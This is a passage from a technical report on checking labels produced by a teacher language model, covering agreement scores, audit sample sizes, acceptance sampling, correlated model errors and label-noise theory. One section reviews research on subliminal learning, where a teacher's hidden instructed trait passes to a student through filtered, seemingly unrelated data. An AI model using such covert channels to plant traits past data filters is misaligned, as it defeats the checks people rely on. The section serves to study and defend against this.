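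Agreement also varied with the number of links people had made, which the overall kappa doesn't show. Gemini matched the human answer exactly on 82.3% of the records where people had linked nothing and 74.2% of those with one link, but only 34.1% of those with two or three links and 13.8% of those with four or more. When the researchers examined these disagreements, they attributed them mostly to human errors, where people had linked features that the advert only implied or had chosen the wrong ones. That makes the human answers a poor reference for these records, but it doesn't show that Gemini's answers were right.

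The work Gemini then did alone was harder than the test. No one had prepared short candidate lists for the 9,627 remaining phrases, so a program ranked the catalogue entries by similarity and gave Gemini up to 100 for each phrase, with an average of 93. That was almost six times as many candidates as in the test, so Gemini had more chances to choose a near match instead of the right entry. The researchers did not measure its agreement with people under these conditions.

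They did run two checks on the output. In one, a program compared every link with the list of candidates and dropped any that Gemini had invented. It found three invented links in 10,928 records, which include the 1,301 from the test. So Gemini almost never made up a catalogue entry, but a link to the wrong entry on the list would pass this check.

In the second check, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra judged 1,445 of the new links. Claude rejected 1.5% and GPT 2.3%. Neither model looked for missed links, and their sample of 1,000 records left out the 1,884 in which Gemini had linked nothing. In the earlier test, Gemini had missed 37% of the links that people made, although some of those human links were wrong. The two judges also had more lenient instructions than Gemini. They could accept a broader feature than the one mentioned, while Gemini was told to choose the exact version fitted to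 the car. The researchers call the check preliminary and warn against treating the 98% pass rate as a measure of precision.

Ventirozos and colleagues also used Gemini to screen the students. They had planned to exclude anyone who agreed poorly with both Gemini and other students, but too few students had labelled the same records, so the rule excluded nobody. They then removed two annotator accounts for poor agreement with Gemini alone, with kappas of 0.03 and 0.23. A manual review supported the decision. In one case, "Alarm" had links to a power socket and a steering wheel. They replaced the 30 affected records with Gemini's answers. Overall agreement between people and Gemini rose from 0.687 to 0.693, but this was inevitable because the researchers had removed the people who disagreed with Gemini most.

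### Whether another annotator is the right standard

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a more careful comparison. At least three people and the model label the same items. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether that person's label or the model's is closer to the others' labels, then repeats this for every person. Because the model is cheaper, it may trail the person by a margin the project chooses, which can be larger when human labels cost more. The model passes if, for at least half of the people, it trails by less than the margin with statistical confidence.

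Suppose that on 100 items the person's label is closer on 15, the model's is closer on 12, and they tie on 73. The model trails by three points, but it would fail even if the allowed margin is ten points, because with so few items the true gap could plausibly be as large as 12. With the same proportions on 300 items, the largest plausible gap would be about eight points and the model would pass.

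This test compares people and the model on the same items, so it would have solved the problem of different records in the car adverts. But the researchers could not have run it on the labels they had. Their 108 shared tasks produced 118 pairs of annotators, so at most five tasks had three or more annotators, which is too few for this test.

Even on shared items, the standard is only as high as people's agreement with each other. The three psychology experts whom Sharma and colleagues consulted about biased thinking had a kappa of 0.20, and a model that only matched this would be of little use as a teacher.

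Models that agree with a person equally often can also differ widely in accuracy. Suppose a person labels 90% of claims correctly. A model that made no mistakes would agree with this person on 90% of the claims. A model that repeated all of the person's mistakes and added an equal number of its own would also agree on 90%, but only 80% of its labels would be correct.

Comparing the teacher with one more annotator makes sense if the project would otherwise have paid one person to label each item. If it would have paid three people per item and taken the majority vote, as Hakimi and colleagues did for their gold labels, it should compare the teacher with that vote. If one model replaces 40 students, the labels also reflect one set of habits instead of 40, and agreement scores do not measure the effect of that change.

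### How many accepted items to check

An audit sample comes from the accepted items themselves, so it avoids the question of whether an earlier test still applies.

If 5% of the labels in a large batch were wrong, a random sample of *n* items would contain no errors with probability 0.95ⁿ. For 59 items, this is 4.8%. So if people check 59 randomly chosen items and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the batch's error rate is below 5%. A limit of 2% requires 149 items without an error, and a limit of 1% requires 299. The sample size needed is approximately 3 divided by the limit.

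The company can allow for some errors by checking more items. To show that the rate is below 5%, it can accept one error in 93 items or two in 124. It has to choose a plan before it starts. If it plans to check 59 items, finds an error and then extends the sample to 93, it gives itself two chances to pass, and its confidence falls below 95%.

Many good batches would also fail a test that allows no errors in a sample of 59. A batch with a true error rate of 2% would pass only 30% of the time. A larger sample with some errors allowed makes it easier to tell a batch with 2% errors from one with 5%.

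If the company wants to estimate the error rate, it should report a range. If people check 50 labels and find 44 correct, that is 88%, but the share correct in the whole batch could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 94%. The formula in many introductory textbooks works badly when nearly all labels are correct. If all 50 were correct, it would give a range from 100% to 100%. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) advises against this formula and recommends an exact method, which gives 93% to 100% in that case.

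They also calculated that in a batch of 1,000 items with a true error rate of 5%, a sample of 100 gives an estimate within about four percentage points either way, and doubling the sample to 200 only narrows this to almost three. They note that researchers often choose the sample size without justifying it, and that most who report an error rate give no range for it.

A check of 50 items gives even less information than its size suggests if people draw the sample before filtering the batch. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, built five sets of logic tests from databases of facts and used a language model to filter out faulty ones. For each set, two annotators judged 50 candidates from before the filtering. Precision could be measured only on the candidates the filter had accepted, which numbered between 22 and 38 per set. The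 lowest reported precision, 0.88, was 22 correct out of 25, so the true value could be anywhere from 69% to 97%. The highest, 1.00, was 28 out of 28, which is compatible with any value above 88%.

Richardson and colleagues conclude that the items their filter kept are "reliably correct". Their figures make that plausible, but do not rule out an error rate of one in ten in any of the five sets. Drawing candidates before filtering also reveals good items that the filter rejected, but drawing the whole sample from the accepted items is a more efficient way to estimate the errors left in the training set.

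The company should also sample whole replies, treating each reply rather than each claim as one item. Claims in the same reply share a topic and a set of documents, so the teacher may get several of them wrong for the same reason. The company therefore learns less from checking ten claims from one reply than from checking one claim from each of ten replies. Klie and colleagues make the same point about spans in a sentence and recommend sampling whole sentences or larger units.

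A simple random sample would consist mostly of replies in which the teacher marked nothing. On the calibration set, only 29% of the accepted replies contained a marked claim. The company can instead check 100 replies from each group and weight the results by the size of the groups. Suppose people find 20 wrong labels among the replies with marked claims and five among those without. The overall error rate is then

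0.29 × 0.20 + 0.71 × 0.05 = 0.094,

or about 9%. The separate figures are more useful than the total. The 20% covers every kind of error in the replies where the teacher marked something, with a range of 13% to 29%. The 5%, with a range of 2% to 11%, covers replies with unsupported claims that the teacher missed altogether. The check on the car adverts left out the corresponding group.

### Acceptance sampling

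The company may not need to know the error rate, only whether it is low enough. Manufacturers have long handled this question with acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks part of a delivery and accepts or rejects all of it. Klie and colleagues applied the method to labelled data. A project first chooses four numbers:

- an error rate that is good enough, such as 1%
- an error rate that is too high, such as 3%
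- the largest acceptable chance of rejecting a good batch, such as 1%
- the largest acceptable chance of accepting a bad batch, such as 10%

These determine a sampling plan, which says how many items to check and how many errors to tolerate. For a batch of 1,000 items and the numbers above, Klie and colleagues give a plan in which people check 428 items and reject the batch if they find more than eight errors. The plan does the following to batches of different quality:

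| Wrong labels in the batch of 1,000 | Errors expected in the sample | Chance of accepting the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 4.3 | 99.7% |
| 20 (2%) | 8.6 | 49% |
| 30 (3%) | 12.8 | 5% |

The plan keeps both risks within their limits. A batch whose error rate falls between the two specified rates has a roughly even chance of being accepted, so the plan is suitable only if the project can tolerate either outcome for a batch with 2% errors.

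Checking 428 items out of 1,000 is a lot of work, but the number of checks needed grows slowly with the size of the batch. Fewer checks are needed if people check the items one at a time and stop as soon as the errors are clearly few or clearly many. Klie and colleagues found that this method needed up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval.

They also simulated the plans on two well-known datasets whose errors other researchers had already counted. CoNLL 2003 contains news sentences with names marked, and IMDB contains film reviews labelled by sentiment. The table uses the same limits of 1% and 3%. The estimation column gives the sample size needed to measure an error rate of about 1% to within one percentage point.

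| Dataset | Items | True error rate | Estimating the rate | One fixed sample | Stopping early, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003 | 3,380 | 6.4% | 803 | 585 | 92 |
| IMDB | 24,799 | 2.0% | 992 | 682 | 462 |

Stopping early saved the most work on CoNLL 2003, where errors were so common that the inspector soon found enough of them to reject the dataset in almost every simulated inspection. The results for IMDB were inconclusive because its error rate lies midway between the two limits. With looser limits of 2% and 5%, most inspections accepted it.

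The method assumes that inspectors make no mistakes. Suppose 1% of the labels in a batch are wrong, but the inspector also marks 2% of the correct labels as wrong. The batch then appears to have 3% errors, and the plan that should accept it 99.7% of the time accepts it only about 5% of the time. In the hospital data described earlier, reviewers disagreed with about 7.5% of the recorded values, and nobody can verify an error rate of 1% when careful people disagree that often.

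Drawing new samples from a rejected batch until one passes also undermines the plan. A batch with 3% errors has a 5% chance of passing on each sample, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. The team should instead correct the labels or change the prompt before drawing another sample.

On the calibration set, about 10% of the replies that passed the company's filter had wrong labels. That is far above these limits, so this plan would almost always reject the batch. The company would have to set higher limits, which means deciding how many wrong labels its detector can tolerate in training.

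### Comparing the mix of labels

Some projects validate their labels without checking any individual ones. With all their human-labelled traces in the prompt, the researchers behind *HarmThoughts* compared how often each label occurred in the human and machine sets. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions *P* and *Q* with their average *M*:

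JSD = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P* / *M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q* / *M*)

Each sum runs over all the labels. The result is 0 bits if the two mixes are identical and 1 bit if they have no labels in common. The researchers found 0.035 bits and took this as a sign of "strong annotation consistency".

The mix of labels can match the human mix even when many sentences have the wrong label. Suppose people label 60% of the sentences as planning, 30% as risk and 10% as filler. If a program shuffled these labels at random among the sentences, the mix would stay the same and the divergence would be 0. But only 0.60² + 0.30² + 0.10² = 46% of the sentences would have the correct label on average, and kappa would be about 0.

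A divergence of 0.035 bits is also a larger difference than it seems. With only two labels, it could mean that one label made up 30% of the human set and about 51% of the machine set. If the difference were spread evenly over 16 labels, a label with a 5% share of one set would have about 8% of the other. Some of this difference may come from the small human sample. If its 691 sentences were independent, chance would account for only about 0.004 bits, but they come from 13 traces, each with its own mix of labels. The divergence therefore can't show whether Claude labelled the sentences differently or was given different ones.

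Comparing the mix of labels can still reveal a serious fault, such as a label that the teacher never uses. But a few held-out traces would have been far better evidence of accuracy. Leaving three of the 13 traces out of the prompt would have provided about 160 human-labelled sentences for measuring how often Claude was right.

### Validating the teacher on a different dataset

Another shortcut is to test the teacher on a public dataset that already has human labels. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, trained detectors to recognise false answers from language models. GPT-5 mini labelled the training and test data, which used questions from four collections, by comparing each answer with a reference answer. The researchers discarded any answer that GPT-5 mini first called false but then judged correct from its own knowledge.

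Fujikawa and Sato could not feasibly label enough of their own data by hand, so they checked GPT-5 mini on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with answers that humans had labelled true or false. They ran 2,000 answers through the same procedure, which discarded 147 of them. On the other 1,853, GPT-5 mini agreed with the human labels 95.3% of the time. It missed only four of the 873 false answers, but it wrongly labelled 83 of the 980 true answers (8.5%) as false.

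Fujikawa and Sato say that the 95.3% applies only to TruthfulQA, and their data show that the error rates can't all be the same on TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini labelled only 7.6% of Llama-3.3-70B's test answers to TriviaQA as false. If it had wrongly rejected 8.5% of the correct answers, as it did on TruthfulQA, it would have labelled more than 7.6% as false even if every answer had been correct. It must therefore have wrongly rejected a smaller share of correct answers on TriviaQA.

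GPT-5 mini may have done worse on other collections. The second check discarded about 7% of the TruthfulQA answers and 3% of the TriviaQA answers, but between 18% and 25% for SQuAD, a set of questions that people wrote about Wikipedia passages. A high discard rate means that GPT-5 mini often contradicted its first verdict, but we can't tell from it how many of the remaining labels are wrong. Fujikawa and Sato also tested their detectors with labels from a second model. This can show whether their results depend on one model's tendencies, but it doesn't compare the labels with human ones.

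Even if a teacher's error rates carried over, its precision would change with the mix of true and false answers. About 47% of the TruthfulQA answers were false, and 91% of the answers that GPT-5 mini called false were in fact false. If only 10% of the answers were false and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 91% to 57%. Its accuracy would fall only from 95% to 92%, so someone who checked only accuracy could miss the problem.

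In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to judge whether Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to mathematics problems were correct. To check these labels, they paid master's students to label 1,000 test solutions from each of three datasets. The students agreed with GPT-4o mini on 90.9% of the algebra problems, 93.4% of the olympiad problems and 94.8% of the Chinese school problems. The difference between the first and last figures is too large to be chance, so GPT-4o mini made more mistakes on the algebra problems than on the Chinese school problems.

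Afzal and colleagues then used the human labels to test their results for Llama. For a second model, Mistral-7B, they used only GPT-4o mini's labels, and they advise readers to treat those results with more caution.

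## Errors that pass the checks

A filter that compares two labels, two runs or two answers relies on an argument with three steps:

1. Separate attempts at the same item seldom make the same mistake.
2. If two attempts agree, they are therefore probably right.
3. A dataset made up of agreed answers is therefore sound.

Researchers can test the claim about mistakes by measuring how often two models are wrong on the same examples. Comparing answers can't reveal a claim that both attempts overlooked or a category that the filter has nearly emptied, but the conclusion about the dataset also assumes that it reveals every flaw.

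### How shared mistakes weaken agreement

Suppose two labellers each answer 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match, so the labellers agree on 68% of the questions, and 64 / 68 = 94% of their shared answers are right.

If the second labeller is just as accurate but repeats 80% of the first one's errors, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the questions. Each is wrong alone on another 4%, which leaves 76% where both are right. They agree on 92% of the questions, but only 76 / 92 = 83% of their shared answers are right, barely more than the 80% that either labeller gets right alone. Agreement rose from 68% to 92% while the filter became almost useless, so a high agreement rate is no evidence that a filter works.

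Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the two error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

share both get wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. For two labellers who are each 80% accurate, the formula gives:

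| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 68% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 76% | 89% |
| 0.39 | 10% | 80% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 92% | 83% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 80% |

The labeller who repeats 80% of the other's errors is in the row for 0.75.

### How often models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. Across 71 models and questions with four options, they chose the same one 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Across 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others.

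Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But accurate models also tended to share errors even when their companies and architectures differed. A better teacher makes fewer mistakes, but a second strong model is more likely to repeat its remaining ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. There were 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the most common answer from 100 people served as the gold label. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of models:

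*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

The nine models gave about as much information as two independent ones. They all gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of these. Independent models with the same error rates would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Unanimity was still useful, since a majority vote was right on only 72% of all pairs. Some of the shared errors are also debatable, because on 22 of the 51 pairs where all nine models disagreed with the gold label, fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen that label. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

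Agreement between two labellers is stronger evidence that a label is right when there are many possible labels, because two wrong answers can then differ. If two labellers had an error correlation of 0.39 and chose the same wrong label 42% of the time when both were wrong, 94% of the labels they agreed on would be right, compared with 87% for yes/no questions.

Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. The most similar pair in Kohli's experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read true/false verdicts from the internal activity of 15 open models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

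This is because correlation affects only the second term of the formula, while the error rates affect both. For the two labellers with 80% accuracy, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 raises the share of correct answers among those they agree on from 88% to 89%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and raising their accuracy to 85% raises the share to 92%. A team choosing a second model should therefore consider its accuracy on the task before considering who developed it.

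Larger groups of models have a similar weakness. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), although the correlations between pairs of models predicted that they would all fail on only about 2%. No method of choosing among the 67 answers could have found the right one for these 17 problems, but an agreement filter might still reject some of them, because the models did not necessarily give the same wrong answer.

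### Repeated answers from one model

Many projects run the same model again, as the invented company does with its teacher. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 attempts per question by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions with four options. At least 40 of the 50 attempts agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Discarding the other 23% lowered the error rate of the most common answer only from 52% to 48%.

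The same rule worked better on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when the model reasoned step by step, cutting the error rate from 42% to 28% while keeping 59% of cases. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4.1, but a current teacher may behave similarly on items that are just as hard for it.

Ding also found that some of the agreement came from the position of the options. A model that tends to choose option C will produce matching answers across attempts, even on questions it can't solve. Shuffling the options between attempts would reveal this bias.

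Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that finds some shared errors without any human labels. It presents a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models agreed on were false. This check alone could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false.

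The check misses the error when two models both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. The company could apply the check by asking its teacher model whether the documents support a claim and then asking, in a new call, whether they fail to support it.

### Wrong answers in the right form

Many filters check only an item's form. *Self-Instruct* used filters to remove instructions that were too long or too short and outputs that just repeated the input. In the review of 200 accepted items described earlier, 92% had a valid instruction and 79% had a suitable input, but only 54% were valid in every part.

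These figures imply that between 71% and 79% of items had both a valid instruction and a suitable input. Since only 54% also had an acceptable output, between a quarter and a third of these well-posed items had a wrong answer. The reviewer noted that most of the faulty items were still in the correct format or partly correct, so a format check would miss them. Running code, recalculating sums or having someone solve the task again could catch such errors.

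A second model call can check content as well as form. Al Sikaiti and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing*, had GPT-5 insert writing errors into the introductions and literature reviews of real research papers and mark the passage that contained each error. GPT-5 then checked whether each passage fitted its category and had suitable boundaries. This process produced 1,100 training passages. The researchers reviewed 100 of the accepted passages themselves, 25 from each category.

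| Type of error GPT-5 was asked to insert | Valid, of 25 |
|---|---|
| Claim about earlier work without a citation | 22 |
| Badly formatted citation | 21 |
| Summary with no link to the paper's own argument | 21 |
| Unclear connection between cited works | 16 |

So one in five passages was still faulty after GPT-5 had approved it. With 100 passages, the true share of valid ones could plausibly be from 71% to 87%, assuming the categories are equally common in the full set. For unclear connections alone, the range is 43% to 82%.

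Al Sikaiti and Kochmar used GPT-5 both to generate the passages and to check them, so that the two steps would interpret the instructions consistently. They warn that the checker may share the generator's biases. If GPT-5 applies the wrong definition of an unclear connection, it will probably write bad examples and then approve them. The audit doesn't show how much the check helped, because nobody measured how many passages were valid before the check.

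### What the teacher leaves out

Checking the teacher's output can find wrong marks but not missing ones. The audit of 100 passages covered only text that GPT-5 had marked. The papers into which GPT-5 inserted errors probably already contained human errors. In 137 texts from the same collection, people marked 395 errors, nearly three per text. They had picked those texts because reviewers had criticised the writing, so the papers GPT-5 altered probably contain fewer human errors. But nobody marked any human errors in those papers, so a detector trained on them learns to treat such errors as good writing.

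To find omissions, people have to read whole items without seeing the teacher's marks. They will miss some errors too, but comparing what two readers found gives an estimate of how many. Suppose one reader finds 40 unsupported claims in a set of replies and another finds 30, with 24 in common. The second reader found 24 of the first reader's 40, or 60%. If that reader also found 60% of all the unsupported claims, there are 30 / 0.60 = 50 in total. Together the two found 46, so about four remain.

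This estimate also assumes that the two readers' errors are independent. If both tend to overlook the same subtle claims, the real number is higher than the estimate. The company could instead plant known errors in its replies and count how many the teacher marks, although planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

### Boundaries that are slightly wrong

An agreement floor on overlap accepts spans with inexact boundaries by design. If the teacher marks the whole correct span plus some extra words, a floor of 0.5 on the Jaccard coefficient accepts any span up to twice the correct length. Random boundary errors may do little harm, but if the teacher always marks too much, the student will probably learn to do the same.

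A model can score well at an overlap threshold of 0.5 even when its marks agree poorly with human ones. Al Sikaiti and Kochmar trained SciBERT, a small language model for scientific text, on the synthetic passages. When they counted any overlap of at least 0.5 as a match, SciBERT reached an F1 of 0.98 on unclear connections. But when they compared its marks with the human ones token by token, Cohen's kappa was −0.02, no better than chance.

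Both scores are possible if, for example, a person marks 60 words of a 100-word passage and a model marks all 100. The Jaccard coefficient is 0.60, so the spans count as a match. Kappa is 0 because the model, by marking every word, has not distinguished any from the rest.

If two runs of the same teacher mark the same extra words, their overlap is perfect, so comparing them won't reveal the error. The company should instead check whether the teacher's spans are longer on average than the human ones in the calibration set. It also needs a clear rule for where a span ends. When four annotators labelled one sentence in Al Sikaiti and Kochmar's data, two marked only "In contrast to most prior work" and two marked the whole sentence. The Jaccard coefficient between these two answers is 6 / 21 = 0.29.

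### Reworded duplicates

A limit on word overlap doesn't detect when the teacher has rephrased a task, as the two versions of the summarising instruction showed. Measurements of novelty based on word overlap have the same problem. *Self-Instruct* compared each generated instruction with the 175 seed instructions and concluded from the ROUGE-L scores that many were new. Low scores show that the wording is new, but some of those instructions could still be seed tasks in other words.

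Rewording is more serious when the original is in the test set, because the student then trains on versions of test questions and its score partly measures memory. Keeping test items out of the teacher's prompt prevents direct copying. But if the test is public, the teacher may have learned its questions in training and may write versions of them unprompted. A project can use embeddings to find the test items closest to each generated item, then have a person or a model judge whether any of them is the same question in different words.

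### Hard and rare cases

Filters keep items that are easy to agree on. Suppose 10% of the company's yes/no decisions are hard, and the teacher is right 95% of the time on easy ones and 60% on hard ones. Its runs are independent for any given decision, and the company keeps an answer only if all runs agree.

| Rule | Hard share of accepted items | Right, among all accepted | Right, among accepted hard items |
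|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10% | 92% | 60% |
| Two runs agree | 6% | 98% | 69% |
| Three runs agree | 4% | 99% | 77% |

The stricter rule gives cleaner data but fewer of the cases that the student most needs to learn. With two runs, 98% of all accepted labels are correct, but almost a third of those for hard items are wrong.

In this example, errors coincide only because both runs struggle with the same items. Shared difficulty explained little of the shared error in Kohli's data. Kohli simulated models that found the same pairs hard but otherwise voted independently, and their majority vote was about 94% accurate. The real majority vote was 72% accurate, and shared difficulty accounted for only about 7% of the gap between that and the accuracy expected from fully independent models. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which may miss items that are hard only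 for models.

A project can detect the loss by comparing the mix of categories, lengths and topics before and after filtering. It can then send some of the rejected items to human annotators, so their time goes to the cases where the teacher is least reliable.

### A consistent misreading of the guidelines

A teacher may apply a rule consistently but differently from the annotators. Its labels then agree between runs and may also match other models' labels. Kohli's nine models seem to have done this with "contradiction". On the 51 pairs where all nine disagreed with the gold label, about half of the errors were "contradiction" labels where people had preferred another label. Only 16.5% of the 1,000 pairs had "contradiction" as their gold label.

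Kohli's prompt named the three labels without defining them. Rewording the prompt raised the majority vote's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.5%. On average, 35% of the people had chosen the models' answer for these 51 pairs, so the models' reading was a minority view but not an absurd one.

A table of gold labels against the teacher's labels makes such a pattern easy to spot, because a misread rule puts many errors in one cell, while random errors spread across the table. If most of the claims the company's teacher misses are true but absent from the documents, the teacher is probably treating "unsupported" as "false", and the prompt needs more examples of such claims.

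### Traits that pass through unrelated data

People could find all of these errors by reading enough of the data. Subliminal learning is different, because a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data that appears to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the basic experiment:

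1. A hidden instruction tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, and a program discards any output that contains anything else.
3. A student with the same base model, meaning the pretrained model from which both start, trains on the numbers without seeing the instruction.
4. Researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the teacher's.

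The signal may not be in any single list. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched them only in how often each number appeared. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. An acceptance rule that looks at one item at a time can't detect such a pattern.

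Researchers disagree about when the effect occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to a training method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of medium size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt.

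Feng and colleagues challenge part of this account. They tuned the learning rate for each size of addition and found the strongest effect with the smallest. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with the smallest addition named cats 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. The effect also grew with the number of different training examples, and far more were needed to produce it when all the weights were trained. Tang and colleagues produced the effect without LoRA in a model with 160 million parameters. Expanding a dataset to tens of thousands of items may therefore strengthen the effect.

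A shared base model matters a great deal, though it may not be necessary. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, Tang and colleagues found that the student preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did in 97% of runs. In those runs, the probability of naming the animal was typically 35 percentage points higher than in the matching control. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, the figures were 14% of runs and 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between a Qwen and an OLMo model for three animals.

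Skills can pass between models as well. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that could count letters with 97.6% accuracy wrote answers to ordinary instructions. A student with the same base model got better at counting letters after training on these answers, but remained far behind the teacher. A control student trained on the base model's own answers stayed at 26.6%. A student from another model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as its control.

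Transfer between model families has been stronger when the teacher writes ordinary text. In an experiment by Draganov and colleagues, described by Feng and colleagues, a teacher with a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom, answered everyday instructions. A rule-based filter and a language model removed answers that seemed to reveal the preference, but students from other families still picked it up. Later work found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers, and people and models could often identify them. This looks more like an ordinary filtering failure than a signal that only related models can learn.

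The company can reduce the risk by choosing a student from a different model family than its teacher. If both must share a base model, it can train a control student on labels from the unmodified base model and compare how the two students behave. Feng and colleagues recommend that this comparison include everyday requests, such as asking for a short story, because direct questions can miss most of the effect.

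## What wrong labels do to training and to testing, in theory

Some wrong labels will remain in the company's batch after every filter and audit. How much they harm the detector depends on their number and on which claims they affect. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, sort the theory by three kinds of noise:

- **Uniform noise:** every label has the same chance of being wrong.
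- **Class-dependent noise:** the chance depends on the true label. A teacher might miss 30% of unsupported claims but wrongly flag only 2% of supported ones.
- **Input-dependent noise:** the chance also depends on the text. A teacher might catch claims that contradict the documents but miss most true claims that the documents never mention.

A language model's errors nearly always depend on the text to some degree. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) points out that researchers often assume a simpler kind of error because they understand little about how real annotation errors arise. These simpler assumptions are still useful because they show which errors a large dataset can make up for.

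### Uniform noise costs data

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is truly unsupported, given everything the student can read. To make as few errors as possible, the student should flag the claim if *p* is above 0.5. If every label flips with probability *r*, the probability that the claim's silver label is "unsupported" is

*q* = (1 − *r*)*p* + *r*(1 − *p*) = *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*p*.

When *p* is 0.5, *q* is also 0.5, and *q* rises with *p* as long as *r* is below one half, so *p* and *q* are always on the same side of 0.5. With 20% noise, for example, a *p* of 0.9 becomes a *q* of 0.74, and a *p* of 0.3 becomes a *q* of 0.38. A student that learned *q* perfectly would therefore make the same decisions as one that learned *p*.

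But the student needs more examples to learn *q* well enough. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how many for a student that picks, from a fixed list of rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. Take a rule that is wrong on a share *d* of all examples. It disagrees with a noisy label if the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round, so its rate of disagreement is

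*d*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *d*)*r* = *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*d*.

The correct rule has a *d* of 0 and disagrees with the labels at rate *r*. Every other rule disagrees more often, so the correct rule still ranks first on average. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes this as noise preserving the expected ordering of the rules.

However, the noise multiplies the gap between the rules by 1 − 2*r*. With clean labels, a rule that is wrong on 5% of claims disagrees with 5% of the labels and the correct rule with none, a gap of five points. With 20% noise, the two rules disagree with 23% and 20% of the labels, a gap of three points. Chance variation in these rates is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap three-fifths as large takes (5/3)², or about 2.8, times as many examples. In general, the number of examples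 needed is roughly proportional to 1 / (1 − 2*r*)².

| Labels flipped at random | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed, relative to clean labels | 1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 25 | 100 |

The same formula can be used to judge whether a filter removes enough errors to justify the items it discards. Under uniform noise, 10,000 labels with 20% errors are worth about 10,000 × 0.6² = 3,600 clean ones. A filter that halves the error rate but discards half the items leaves labels worth about 5,000 × 0.8² = 3,200 clean ones, so the company would do slightly better without it. If 40% of the labels are wrong, the same filter raises the value of the batch from about 400 clean labels to 1,800.

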